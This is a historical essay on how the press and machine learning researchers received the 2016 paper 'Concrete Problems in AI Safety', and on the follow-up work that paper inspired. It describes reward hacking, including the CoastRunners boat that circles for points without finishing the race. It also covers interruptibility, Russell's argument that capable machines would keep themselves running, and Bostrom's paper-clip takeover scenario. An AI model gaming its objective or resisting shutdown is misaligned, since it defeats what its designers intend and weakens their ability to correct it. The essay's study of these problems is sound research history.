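# How researchers and the press received "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", 2016–2017

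## What did the paper propose, and whom did its authors want to persuade?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, released in June 2016 by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, is a research paper about accidents in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data or from trial and error instead of following rules written by a programmer. The authors defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from the poor design of an AI system. They described five research problems about such accidents and proposed first experiments on each. At the time, much of the public talk about the dangers of AI concerned machines that did not exist. The authors wanted to persuade machine learning researchers that they could start working on safety immediately.

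The two lead authors, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, worked at Google Brain, Google's research group for deep neural networks, as did Dan Mané. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford University and Paul Christiano at the University of California, Berkeley. John Schulman worked at OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory about six months old. Christiano's printed affiliation was only Berkeley, but according to the acknowledgements, he did less than half of his work on the paper at OpenAI and as a contractor for Theiss Research, and had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology.

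Two of the institutions announced the paper. On 21 June, in OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), Christiano and Greg Brockman wrote that many machine learning researchers had wondered how much safety research was possible yet. In Google's post of 22 June, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) complained that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and said the five problems were minor at the time but would matter for future systems. Because an author of the paper helped write each post, the posts are good evidence of what the authors hoped readers would take from it, but not of how anyone else received it.

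### The argument before June 2016

The best-known of the speculative works was *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom worried that a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans in nearly every field, might pursue a badly specified goal with disastrous results for everyone. In the standard example, a machine whose goal is to make paper clips takes over the world to make more of them. The machine has no malice and is doing exactly what its designers asked.

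In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that people on both sides of the argument signed. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, lists all three founders of the AI laboratory DeepMind among the first 70 or so signatories. It also lists Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies risks from very advanced AI. The list under the letter itself, Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), includes Steinhardt, Christiano and Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI and a public critic of long-term fears about AI. The letter already included the claim that researchers had "concrete research directions" open to them. But Etzioni and Yudkowsky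 could both sign it, and it resolved little of their disagreement. Amodei and colleagues noted that the research agenda attached to the letter covered several other topics and discussed accidents only briefly.

Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu and Amodei's former boss, gave the doubters their best line in a February 2015 interview, which survives as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. Ng said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. The problem might be pressing in hundreds of years, he said, but nobody could do anything productive about it now. He was still making the comparison on 9 March 2016, when *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported it from a conference in San Francisco.

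Ng's comparison combines two claims, that dangerous machines are very far off and that nobody can usefully work on them yet. Amodei and colleagues answered the second claim but offered no forecast that would contradict the first.

### Accidents from a wrong objective

A machine learning system typically has an objective function, a formal score that it is trained to maximise. For a speech recogniser, the score might be the share of words it transcribes correctly. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives rewards for some results, and the score is the total reward. Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, or may know the right one but find it impractical to check often. The objective may also be right, but the system may cause harm because it is still learning or lacks good data.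 The paper illustrates all five problems with a fictional office-cleaning robot.

Negative side effects, a form of wrong objective, arise because an objective function covers only a few of the many things in the world. In the paper's example, a robot must carry a box across a room and a vase stands in the way. To illustrate with figures that are not from the paper, suppose the robot earns 10 points for moving the box and loses 1 point per step. The direct route takes 4 steps and breaks the vase, for a score of 10 − 4 = 6. The detour takes 6 steps and leaves the vase intact, for a score of 10 − 6 = 4. A robot that maximises its score therefore breaks the vase. A penalty for breaking it would change the robot's choice only if it exceeded 2 points.

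That penalty protects only vases. The room also has walls and electrical sockets, and a designer cannot set a penalty for every possible disruption in advance. An alternative is to penalise change to the environment in general. Amodei and colleagues reject the crudest version, which penalises the robot for the distance between the room's present state and its initial state, because such an agent would resist all change, including natural change and the actions of other people. In the illustration, suppose the robot loses 3 points for every object, apart from the box, that ends up different from how it started. The vase is safe again. But if a colleague takes a book from a shelf, the robot's score for the detour falls from 4 to 1, even though the robot didn't move the book. If putting the book back takes 2 extra steps, the robot scores 2 by doing so, and it will take the book away from the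 colleague.

A better baseline is the room as it would have been if the robot had stood still. The colleague would have taken the book anyway, so the robot isn't penalized for its absence, and returning it would count as interference.

| What the robot does on the detour | Penalty for any change since the start | Penalty for change the robot caused |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the book with the colleague | 10 − 6 − 3 = 1 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
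| Puts the book back | 10 − 8 = 2 | 10 − 8 − 3 = −1 |

The authors saw problems here too. Standing still is not always harmless, for instance when the robot is holding something heavy. Much also depends on how the designer measures difference, since a spinning fan may count as a constant feature of the room or as a constant change in it. The authors considered penalising the robot's capacity to influence its surroundings, but pointed out that a robot might then smash the vase to remove its option of smashing it later. They presented these ideas as preliminary and suggested a modest experiment: have an agent move a block through a toy world full of vases, rearrange the vases at random every time, and see whether the agent learns to avoid them without being explicitly told to.

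Reward hacking, which also comes from a wrong objective, occurs when a system scores well in a way its designer did not intend. A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one that earns reward for cleaning up can make messes to clean. If the designer rewards bleach use because it goes with good cleaning, the robot can pour bleach down the drain. In one of the paper's real cases, an evolutionary algorithm meant to produce a timekeeping circuit instead produced a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby computer.

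Amodei and colleagues argued that these blunders are a topic for research because they have general causes beyond the mistakes of individual designers. An agent often sees its goal only through imperfect sensors, a proxy that tracks the goal in ordinary conditions stops tracking it under heavy optimisation, and some physical device has to compute the reward, so a capable agent might tamper with it. They listed ten partial defences and noted weaknesses in most of them. A cap on total reward, for example, would not stop the robot from closing its eyes. To test which learning methods keep an agent working on the outside world, they proposed richer versions of the "delusion box", an environment in which an agent can distort its own perceptions.

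### Accidents despite a right objective

Scalable oversight is the problem of keeping a system's behaviour right when humans can check only a little of it. The cleaning robot, for example, should throw away sweet wrappers but set aside lost phones. It could get this right by asking everyone in the office about every object, but then it would be useless. The authors framed the problem as a variant of reinforcement learning in which the agent sees its reward only some of the time and has to find easier-to-check signals that predict it, such as visible dirt. They proposed starting with a simple control task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and showing the agent its reward on a random 10 per cent of attempts to test whether it could learn nearly as fast as an agent that always sees the reward. They suggested trying Atari games next.

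Safe exploration means learning by trial without trying actions that do serious or irreversible harm. The robot may experiment with mopping strategies but should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Engineers can often write such prohibitions by hand, for example by making a robot helicopter override its own learning and climb whenever it gets too near the ground. That works when the designers know everything that can go wrong, which is unlikely for a power grid. According to the authors, researchers had already studied this problem more than the other four. The authors wanted a varied set of toy environments with avoidable traps as a common benchmark.

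The last problem is distributional shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it encounters in use. A robot trained to clean factory floors may use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash the office pets with soap. A speech recogniser trained only on clean recordings will do badly on noisy ones and still report high confidence in its wrong answers, which several of the authors had seen for themselves. One standard remedy assumes that the inputs change while the relation between inputs and correct answers stays fixed. The authors objected that nobody can test this assumption, so a system that relies on it may fail silently. They proposed training a speech system on a standard dataset and checking whether it estimates its uncertainty accurately on noisy and accented speech.

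### Two audiences

Amodei gave the fullest account of the motives a year later, to Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. The interview was for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money and work do the most good. By then Amodei had moved to OpenAI and was recruiting for its safety team. He recalled being unhappy with two groups. People who wrote about AI safety used abstract terms, such as utility functions and incentives, to discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work that humans do. He did not find their discussions "actionable". Machine learning researchers largely took AI safety to mean a fear that machines would malevolently attack their creators, or worried that any talk of safety would feed that fear. Amodei's response was to choose problems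 that were conceptually similar to the distant ones but that researchers could test now. He conceded that the work might prove to be ordinary machine learning with no bearing on the powerful systems of the future.

This fits what Amodei had told the Future of Life Institute ten weeks after the paper's release, though the tone had since sharpened. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* (Conn, 2016), he called the work of Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought-provoking. He also gave a more scholarly reason for writing the paper: the machine learning papers on these problems were scattered across largely unrelated fields, and many predated the recent advances in neural networks.

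The paper's wording suits both audiences. Early in the introduction, the authors say they believe AI is likely to be overwhelmingly beneficial. They argue that accidents can be discussed without invoking extreme scenarios, and that invoking them can lead to imprecise speculation. They cite two academic critics, Ernest Davis and Neil Lawrence, for this complaint. They list fairness, privacy and other social problems as related concerns, and describe MIRI's research as more philosophical than their own. They still expect the problems they propose to become more important as systems become more capable, and think that work on them will be useful against both near and distant risks.

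Amodei made the appeal to sceptics explicit in a talk soon after the release, probably at a technical workshop on 27 June for which Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists him as a speaker. In the recording, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, he quotes Ng's line about Mars and agrees with a lot of it. He accepts that it may be too early to worry about overpopulation on Mars, but adds that people can and should study overpopulation on Earth, and that much of what they learn may apply to Mars if anyone goes there. The weakness of this reply is that it depends on lessons from weak systems carrying over to very powerful ones, which no experiment available in 2016 could show.

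In the acknowledgements, the authors thank people from both audiences. They name Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind; Peter Norvig, Google's director of research and co-author of the standard AI textbook; and Jeff Dean, who led Google Brain. In the same paragraph, which gives nobody's employer, they thank Jessica Taylor of MIRI, and Holden Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism. Karnofsky (2016) disclosed that week, in a piece also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, that four of the six authors were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy.

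The range of authors was deliberate, according to *Building Anthropic*, a much later filmed conversation among the founders of Anthropic, the AI company that Amodei and Olah helped to start. A speaker who, from the context, is Olah calls the paper "almost a kind of political project". The aim was to collect problems that people already found reasonable and to recruit credible authors from several institutions. The speaker remembers talking to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publication. This account comes from someone with a stake in the paper, but it doesn't seem boastful, since the speaker also thinks the five problems were not really the right ones. Those conversations may have influenced any praise from inside Google, because some researchers there heard the case for the paper before the public did.

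## How did journalists report the paper?

About two weeks before *Concrete Problems* came out, journalists had covered another safety paper with a Google connection. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau of Google's DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examines how stopping a reinforcement learning agent in the middle of a task can bias what it learns. In the paper's example, a robot gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. When it rains, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets less reward from outdoor trips than it otherwise would and learns to stay in. Orseau and Armstrong proved that some standard learning methods already avoid this bias and that others need only a small change.

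eWeek's *Google Researchers Explore Ways to Ensure Safety of Future AI Systems* (2016) used the phrase "kill switch for rogue AI systems", and Templeton (2016) used much the same term in *Google's developing its own version of the Laws of Robotics* for ExtremeTech. MIRI's newsletter, which the Future of Life Institute reposted, described the coverage as "often hyperbolic" and listed BBC News, Newsweek and Gizmodo among the outlets. MIRI had a stake in the coverage because Armstrong was also affiliated with MIRI. The reporters' wording was partly excusable, since the paper itself describes a human operator pressing a "big red button".

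### Engineers, jokes and doomsday

Journalists covered *Concrete Problems* more calmly. On 23 June, eWeek ran a summary that quoted Google's and OpenAI's announcements and treated the paper as part of Google's growing interest in safety. PC Magazine (2016) distinguished *Concrete Problems* from the earlier kill-switch paper, explaining that the newer paper was about how to avoid needing a kill switch.

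Some reporters presented the authors as practical engineers correcting doomsday talk. Ethan Chiel's story for Fusion, now on Splinter as *Google scientists are tackling the most dangerous AI out there: Roombas having accidents*, welcomed the paper as "a refreshing break" from far-fetched concerns. Chiel listed superintelligence alongside rampaging nanobots and the possibility that we live in a simulation. As evidence that the authors agreed, he cited Olah's complaint about "hypothetical and speculative" discussion. Crowe (2016), in *Google's Top 5 AI Safety Concerns*, a story for the trade site The Robot Report, used the same words to contrast Google with the "doom-and-gloom" conversations. Olah's post does lend itself to this reading, but the authors also expected their five problems to become more important as systems became more capable, which Fusion's story did not mention.

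Jokes were at least as common, and many relied on Isaac Asimov, the science-fiction writer whose Three Laws of Robotics include a ban on robots harming people. Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Safety Rules Are Way More Boring Than Asimov’s* opened with the good news that Google didn't want a robot to knock over grandma's vase. The Verge joked that the paper's title was a fancy way of asking how to stop "Terror-Bots" from killing everyone in their sleep, then described the paper fairly carefully. Its story survives as a Tech Lighting News repost, *Google's AI researchers say these are the five key problems* (2017). Engadget's *Google's AI fears are adorably mundane, for now* (2016) told readers to put away their plans for an underground bunker. Fast Company's *Google creates its own laws of robotics* quoted all three of Asimov's laws before explaining the paper at length.

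Boing Boing joked in *Cataloging the problems facing AI researchers* (2016) that mortgage brokers who earned big commissions by mis-selling subprime loans were reward hacking. The comparison explains reward hacking better than the robot example does, because it shows that the problem lies in the measure being rewarded and arises with people as well as machines.

Only a few reporters tied the paper to the fate of humanity. According to ITPro's *Read Google's five rules for human-friendly AI*, the five questions were meant to prevent a future in which robots rule humankind. Android Authority's *Google outlines some key ways to keep an AI from taking over the world* connected them to what Bostrom calls the "control problem" and warned of "existential catastrophe". It suggested that Google had carefully chosen harmless examples. The article's own example of a negative side effect was an AI that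 converts the solar system's raw materials into a computer to calculate the digits of pi.

Android Authority went well beyond the paper when it wrote that each problem must be addressed before general-purpose AI could safely go ahead. Yet it understood Bostrom's worry better than the outlets that laughed at it. Gizmodo contrasted the cleaning robot with "a sentient superintelligence that wants to enslave us", and The Verge contrasted it with AI becoming "murderously sentient". Bostrom's paper-clip machine is dangerous because it has the same kind of badly specified goal as the cleaning robot and far more power, and it needs no sentience or malice. Amodei drew the same connection in an August 2016 interview with Seth Baum, saying that the paper's problems lead to some of Bostrom's scenarios when the system is more powerful than humans (Conn 2016, *Transcript*). So the contrast between practical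 engineers and doomsayers that attracted reporters to the paper was partly based on a misunderstanding of the doomsayers.

### How the paper became Google's

| Outlet | Named in the headline | Credited in the story | Fears about superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| eWeek | Google researchers | All four institutions | Raised through the "kill switch" |
| Fusion | Google scientists | All four institutions | Dismissed as far-fetched |
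| Crowe, The Robot Report | Google | All four, but the concerns are Google's | Set aside in Olah's words |
| Engadget | Google | Google | Joked about and set aside |
| The Verge | Google's AI researchers | Google | Joked about and called remote |
| Gizmodo | Google | Google | Mocked |
| Fast Company | Google | Google Brain | Not discussed |
| Boing Boing | AI researchers | Google researchers "and some colleagues" | Not discussed |
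| ITPro | Google | Olah of Google, with three partners | Kept |
| Android Authority | Google | Google | Kept |

Nine of these ten headlines name Google, and half of the stories credit nobody else. This was understandable, since three of the six authors, including both lead authors, worked at Google Brain. Google was also much better known than OpenAI, then a six-month-old nonprofit, and several outlets copied or paraphrased the list of questions in Google's blog post. Even OpenAI's announcement described the paper as "led by Google Brain researchers". Krakovna (2016), writing for the Future of Life Institute, named only Google Brain in the headline, *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, and mentioned the other institutions in the text.

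Still, the credit changed what readers thought the paper was. Six researchers had published a list of open questions for their colleagues, but headlines at ITPro and Fast Company described a company issuing rules or laws. The Verge did remind its readers that "these are questions, not answers". One reader, commenting on a copy of the Fast Company story on the hobbyist site DIY Drones, concluded that Google would use its development tools to stop people from building robots it disapproved of. The researchers had drawn on several institutions to make the paper credible, but anyone who learned of it through the press would have missed much of that effort.

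### What readers learned from the cleaning robot

Reporters could use the paper's cleaning robot to illustrate all five problems, and they could describe a broken vase without explaining what an objective function is. CIOL's article, *Google researching on how to build an honest robot*, changed the vase to two vases and a lamp. The example also let outlets with no technical audience cover a long technical paper.

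Press coverage made the paper seem to be about robots. The Verge noted that the paper used a cleaning robot as its example "for PR reasons", but then told readers that the problems applied to any AI that controls a robot. They also apply to software with no body, such as a speech recogniser that reports high confidence in its wrong answers. Engadget was inconsistent. It claimed that a robot, unlike software, can kill someone while trying new things, but a few paragraphs later it quoted the paper's warning about AI in industrial processes and health care, where small accidents could cause "a justified loss of trust".

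In Conn's transcript, Amodei gives a more serious example. Google's photo software had labelled people of colour as gorillas the year before, and he explains this as a case of distributional shift: the training data had contained too few people with darker skin, and the system didn't recognise that it was seeing something unfamiliar. The error had insulted real people, but eWeek mentioned Google Photos only as a product that uses machine learning. A reader who knew the paper through its examples of mops and vases could easily have thought that none of its accidents had happened yet. Some reporters did use more serious examples. Fusion mentioned crashes involving self-driving cars, and Fast Company imagined a self-driving car taking a shortcut through the food court of a shopping mall.

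### Did the media understand it?

Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the paper, said in an interview that the media "understood actually pretty well", which had surprised him a little. He remembered most stories having titles like "Google Gets Practical About AI Concerns" or "Google Addressing AI Concerns Responsibly", and contrasted them with alarmist stories about Terminator robots.

None of the ten headlines in the table closely matches his recollection. eWeek's comes nearest, and Gizmodo's and Engadget's are much less respectful. But he was judging tone, and he was largely right about it. Most reporters understood that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" did not predict a robot uprising. Much of the "kill switch" coverage did not show the same understanding of its subject.

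Journalists did less well at explaining the five problems. They did worst on scalable oversight, which is about how an AI behaves in the cases that nobody checks. Gizmodo reduced it to a robot that keeps asking where the mop is, and Fusion to a robot that bugs people for instructions. Android Authority described it as humans receiving too much data from the AI. Google was partly to blame, because its blog post explained the problem by saying that asking for feedback too often "would be annoying", and Boing Boing reprinted that list of problems.

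The Verge suggested that distributional shift might be easily solved by giving the robot a Factory Mode and telling it when it is in a factory. That works only if the designer has foreseen the new setting and someone remembers to tell the robot. The paper is about cases where these conditions aren't met. ITPro described safe exploration as not damaging objects during a task, which is closer to avoiding side effects.

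Fast Company's account was much better. It explained how a robot might receive its reward only when a person confirms that the room is clean, and learn in the meantime that dirt on the floor is a sign of a messy room. This is close to what "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed, but the paper offered it as a setting for experiments, and Fast Company reported it as Google Brain's solution.

Amodei's good experience also did not extend to coverage of the wider subject. That November, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell were still complaining of "misrepresentations in the media". They objected to the idea that the danger must come from machines spontaneously becoming conscious and malevolent. Gizmodo and The Verge had made the same mistake in June while praising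 or teasing Google for being sensible.

### Eric Schmidt's article

On 28 June, a week after the paper's release, Fortune published *Let's Stop Freaking Out About Artificial Intelligence* (Schmidt and Thrun, 2016), an opinion article about AI that never mentions *Concrete Problems*. Eric Schmidt was executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Sebastian Thrun, who had worked on self-driving cars, ran the online education company Udacity. They compared fear of AI to early fears about electricity and the Kodak camera. They wrote that doomsday scenarios deserved "thoughtful consideration" and that the right response was to get to work instead of panicking. They also said that Google and many other companies were doing rigorous safety research, such as making sure people can interrupt an AI system and making systems robust to cyberattacks. The first example is the subject of Orseau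 and Armstrong's paper, and neither is one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems*.

Readers took nearly opposite messages from Eric Schmidt's article on AI. In *Google: ‘Stop Freaking Out’ About AI*, written for The Robot Report, Crowe (2016) summed it up as "do not fear" AI. He listed the five problems as proof that Google's concerns were practical and noted that Google had a lot to gain from AI. Business Insider headlined its short news report *Eric Schmidt says AI doomsday scenarios 'worth thoughtful consideration'*. MIRI's newsletter announced that Schmidt had come out "in favor of AI safety research" and quoted only the paragraph that supported this.

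Crowe's reading fits the whole article better, since Schmidt and Thrun end by saying that their excitement far outweighs any "hypothetical, long-term concerns". But MIRI, which wanted allies, had noticed a real change of emphasis. Three months earlier, Schmidt had told an audience at Columbia University that fears about computers running amok were the stuff of movies, as Roberts (2016) reported in *Google’s Schmidt Says Computers Not a Threat to Humans or Jobs*. In June he still thought the fears were overblown, but he now also cited safety research as something Google did.

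### The apocalypse returns

Press coverage was less calm in 2017 than in June 2016. That year, OpenAI and DeepMind published an experiment in which an agent learned from human judgements of its behaviour instead of a hand-written reward function. In its headline, Wired described the two laboratories as heading off the "Robot Apocalypse". Patel covered the same work for Inverse in *Google and Elon Musk's Open A.I. Tag-Team Against an A.I. Rebellion*. In December, DeepMind used games to study whether AI systems learn to cheat, a question close to reward hacking. Meyer (2017) covered that study for Fortune under a headline about whether AI can "Break Free and Kill Us All".

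The researchers had not changed their message, but Axios (2017) ran its item about the human-judgement experiment under a headline about preventing an "AI apocalypse". The item quoted Amodei's advice to study "the relatively mundane things that go wrong in AI systems today", which he thought "less scary and a lot saner" than talking about a problem 50 years away.

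## Did machine learning researchers treat safety as part of their own work?

In August 2016, Amodei told Seth Baum that the AI community's reaction to *Concrete Problems* had been "extremely positive", according to Conn's transcript. The only researcher he named was Oren Etzioni, a public critic of long-term fears about AI, who had said in a news story that the right people were asking the right questions. Amodei thought critics like Etzioni had objected mainly to vagueness. The paper addressed this by posing problems that a researcher could write a paper on.

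The story ran in MIT Technology Review on the day the paper came out, and Amodei left out the second half of Etzioni's remark: "As for the right answers—time will tell." Etzioni told the magazine that the problems were specific enough for real research, but that it was unclear whether the experiments would be useful in practice. He welcomed the research but still did not accept the long-term worry behind it. By November, Dafoe and Russell were replying in the same magazine to an article in which Etzioni argued that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat to humanity.

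Amodei also told Baum that he hadn't met anyone who thought researchers should ignore safety. Some saw it as other people's work, which he didn't mind as long as enough researchers worked on it. But anyone who thought the paper was a waste of time had little reason to tell its lead author, so his account is weak evidence about researchers he didn't talk to.

### Opinion in mid-2016

A survey already under way when the paper came out is a better guide to general opinion. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. They received 352 responses (21 per cent) between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, which both wanted more safety research, supported the survey. The invitation didn't mention the subject,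 to avoid attracting only people with strong views.

Some of the questions concerned Stuart Russell's argument about highly advanced AI. Russell argued that a machine that maximises a function of only some features of the world will often push the other features to extreme values, even if people care about them. *Concrete Problems* makes a similar point about negative side effects. Russell added that a sufficiently capable machine would try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both would help it finish its task.

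| Question | Low answers | Middle answer | High answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Russell's argument point at an important problem? | No: 30% | Moderately important: 31% | Important, or among the most important: 39% |
| How valuable is work on it now, compared with other problems in AI? | Less or much less: 63% | As valuable: 28% | More or much more: 8% |
| How much should society prioritise AI safety research? | Less or much less: 11% | As much as now: 41% | More or much more: 47% |

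Most respondents accepted that Russell had found a real problem, but most also thought other work was a better use of time for now. Grace's *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2016) described the results more favourably, reporting "broad support" for both the premises and the conclusions of AI safety arguments. The figures justify this for the premises, but whether they justify it for the conclusions depends on the survey question. The question about society's priorities defined safety research broadly enough to include making machine learning algorithms easier to interpret, which a researcher could support without worrying about the problem Russell described. A researcher who rated that problem "less valuable than other problems" could still think that somebody should study it.

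The survey gives a baseline for the views of the audience that Amodei and colleagues wanted to persuade. In mid-2016, those researchers were closer to Andrew Ng's view that safety work was premature than to the view that the danger was imaginary. The survey can't measure the paper's effect, because it closed a week after the release and its questions covered Russell's argument, not the paper's five problems.

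### "Good ML"

Amodei's account in July 2017 was more mixed. He told Wiblin that most people at OpenAI thought safety was worth thinking about, but that many of them doubted anyone could work on it yet. He had been trying to change their minds with *Concrete Problems* and the new experiment on learning from human judgements. Some people told him they now saw how to do safety work. Others replied that this work was machine learning and that they didn't see its connection to AGI. Amodei described OpenAI as attracting people who already thought about AGI, so this doubt was probably more common elsewhere.

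Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer active in effective altruism, heard the same doubt from university researchers. He spent most of July 2017 trying to work out how seriously to take the risk from superintelligence. After a little over a week, Kaufman (2017) guessed in *Superintelligence Risk Project Update* that most machine learning researchers thought AGI was too far away to prepare for. He wrote that they saw the approach of *Concrete Problems* as "good ML" but "not additionally valuable" against superintelligence. Researchers working towards AGI more often expected the lessons of present systems to carry over.

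Two professors let Kaufman publish their views under their names. Michael Littman of Brown University had only skimmed the paper. In Kaufman's *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017), he describes getting better at specifying what people care about as a great research problem. He was working on it himself and had co-written one of the earlier experiments on training agents with human feedback. But he saw no use for it in long-term safety, because nobody knew what AGI would look like. Bryce Wiedenbeck of Swarthmore College had looked at both *Concrete Problems* and the human-judgement experiment. According to Kaufman's *Conversation with Bryce Wiedenbeck* (2017), he thought both contributed to machine learning but were very unlikely to make AGI safer. This was partly because much of this work tries to infer a utility function, which ranks outcomes for a person on a single scale, and he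 thought such functions described human behaviour badly.

Kaufman's "most" is an impression, not a count. In *Superintelligence Risk Project*, Kaufman (2017) thanked 15 people by name and several others anonymously. Three of the 15 had co-written *Concrete Problems*, and others already worked on AI risk. Another researcher withdrew a finished write-up. Still, his impression agrees with the much larger survey of the year before, in which researchers also accepted that there was a problem but had doubts about the timing.

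Kaufman at first thought the two sides disagreed mainly about how far off AGI was. By 18 July, in *Superintelligence Risk Project Update II* (2017), he had decided that this was wrong. Much of the disagreement was about whether work on today's systems would transfer to very different ones, and he found strong intuitions on both sides but little argument. He asked Wiedenbeck why future systems would look so different from present ones, but they made no progress on the question.

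Amodei would have taken "good ML" as partial agreement, since he says in Kaufman's *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017) that safety research should be worth doing as ordinary machine learning, even for someone who doesn't care about distant risks. He argued that researchers had put most of their effort into making machines predict and act, and much less into giving them complicated goals. If prediction and action got far enough ahead, people might build AGI with little practice at telling it what they wanted. Kaufman asked why anyone should work on this for altruistic reasons if companies also want machines that do what people intend. Amodei answered that safety research is somewhat useful in the short run and more useful in the long run, so the field will tend to do too little of it.

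The sceptics' position therefore matters in practice, because researchers who value the work only for its present uses will do only the part that is useful now, and by Amodei's argument that part is too small. Kaufman worried that the field might come to see safety as something it didn't do, because the researchers he spoke to often strongly disliked MIRI's work and the public warnings of Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI. He suspected that most of the technical work would be easier to do later, but he still wanted some people to do it now, because respected machine learning researchers who also cared about losing control of AI would make a split between the field and safety work less likely.

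### The boat that never finished

Researchers can doubt a research agenda and still work on it, so their work is evidence as well as their opinions. In its June 2016 announcement, OpenAI reported that some of the five problems were already being added to Gym, its public collection of tasks for reinforcement learning. That December, Jack Clark and Amodei published an example of reward hacking on OpenAI's website, *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*. They had trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a motorboat racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and circled there, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average without finishing the race.

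Amodei told Wiblin that the boat's circling was in one sense the correct solution, since it earned the most points. He concluded that a designer can look at a reward function, think its meaning is clear, and still fail to foresee the behaviour it will produce. The example involved only one agent in one game and came with no remedy, but it gave the paper's argument a vivid, unplanned failure by a modern learning agent, which it had lacked.

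Amodei had also hoped to test distributional shift with Universe, the OpenAI software behind the boat race, which connected agents to thousands of browser games. He wanted to train an agent on one racing game and watch how it misbehaved in another. But the way Universe ran its games was poorly suited to the learning algorithms, and by July 2017 OpenAI was putting less effort into it.

### Learning a goal from human choices

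In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) tested a possible remedy by training an agent on human judgements. The agent begins by acting more or less at random. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equally good, or declines to compare them. A neural network called the reward model learns to assign rewards that would explain the person's choices. The agent trains to maximise those predicted rewards, and its new behaviour supplies the clips for the next round.

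The reward model turns rewards into predictions about the person. If it assigns clip A a total reward of *a* and clip B a total of *b*, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is

e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*).

For example, totals of 2 for A and 1 for B (figures not from the paper) give A a probability of about 73 per cent. If the person picks B, training adjusts the model to give B a higher probability. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time, which lowers the 73 per cent to about 71. To choose which clips to show, they trained several reward models and looked for pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. This method was rough and made the results worse on some tasks.

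Contractors made the choices after reading a description of the task one or two sentences long. They took three to five seconds over an average comparison. For eight simulated robot tasks a person made 700 comparisons, which takes 35 to 58 minutes at that speed. Across all the experiments with human feedback, including Atari games, the contractors worked for 30 minutes to five hours per task and judged less than 1 per cent of what the agent did. From this feedback the agent learned most of the tasks without ever seeing the true score. On some tasks it did better than an agent trained on the true score, perhaps because human judgements rewarded partial progress more helpfully. A simulated robot also learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback, although it is unclear how anyone would write a reward function for one.

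This is work on scalable oversight. *Concrete Problems* had proposed hiding the true reward from the agent on most attempts. In this experiment the agent never saw it and learned from a small number of human choices instead. The experiment also bears on reward hacking, because it removes the risk that a designer will write a bad reward function. But an agent can still exploit errors in the reward model. Christiano and colleagues found that they could prevent this by collecting new judgements throughout training. Their method also needs a person who can recognise good behaviour in a clip of a second or two, which is easy for a backflip but much harder for something like financial advice. Amodei described the work to Wiblin as a little progress on one safety problem.

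Christiano and Amodei co-wrote both *Concrete Problems* and the paper reporting the experiment. The later paper's introduction cites *Concrete Problems* once, beside Bostrom and Russell, as a source of recent concern about machines with the wrong objectives. For the method, the paper credits other researchers, above all Akrour and colleagues, who had trained simpler agents on human preferences in 2012 and 2014. Its own contribution was to make the approach work with deep neural networks on much harder tasks. The line of research was therefore older than *Concrete Problems*, which gave it a new name and a new reason to pursue it.

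### DeepMind's small worlds

Researchers at DeepMind came closest to building the toy environments that *Concrete Problems* had asked for. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (November 2017), which Fortune covered under its "Kill Us All" headline, Jan Leike and colleagues presented eight tiny worlds laid out as grids of squares. In each world, the agent can see its reward but not a separate performance score, which measures what the designer really wants.

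In one world, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The reward depends only on how quickly the agent reaches the goal, but the performance score also falls if the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck for good. Another world is a simplified boat race in which the agent can collect reward by stepping back and forth over one checkpoint instead of going around the track.

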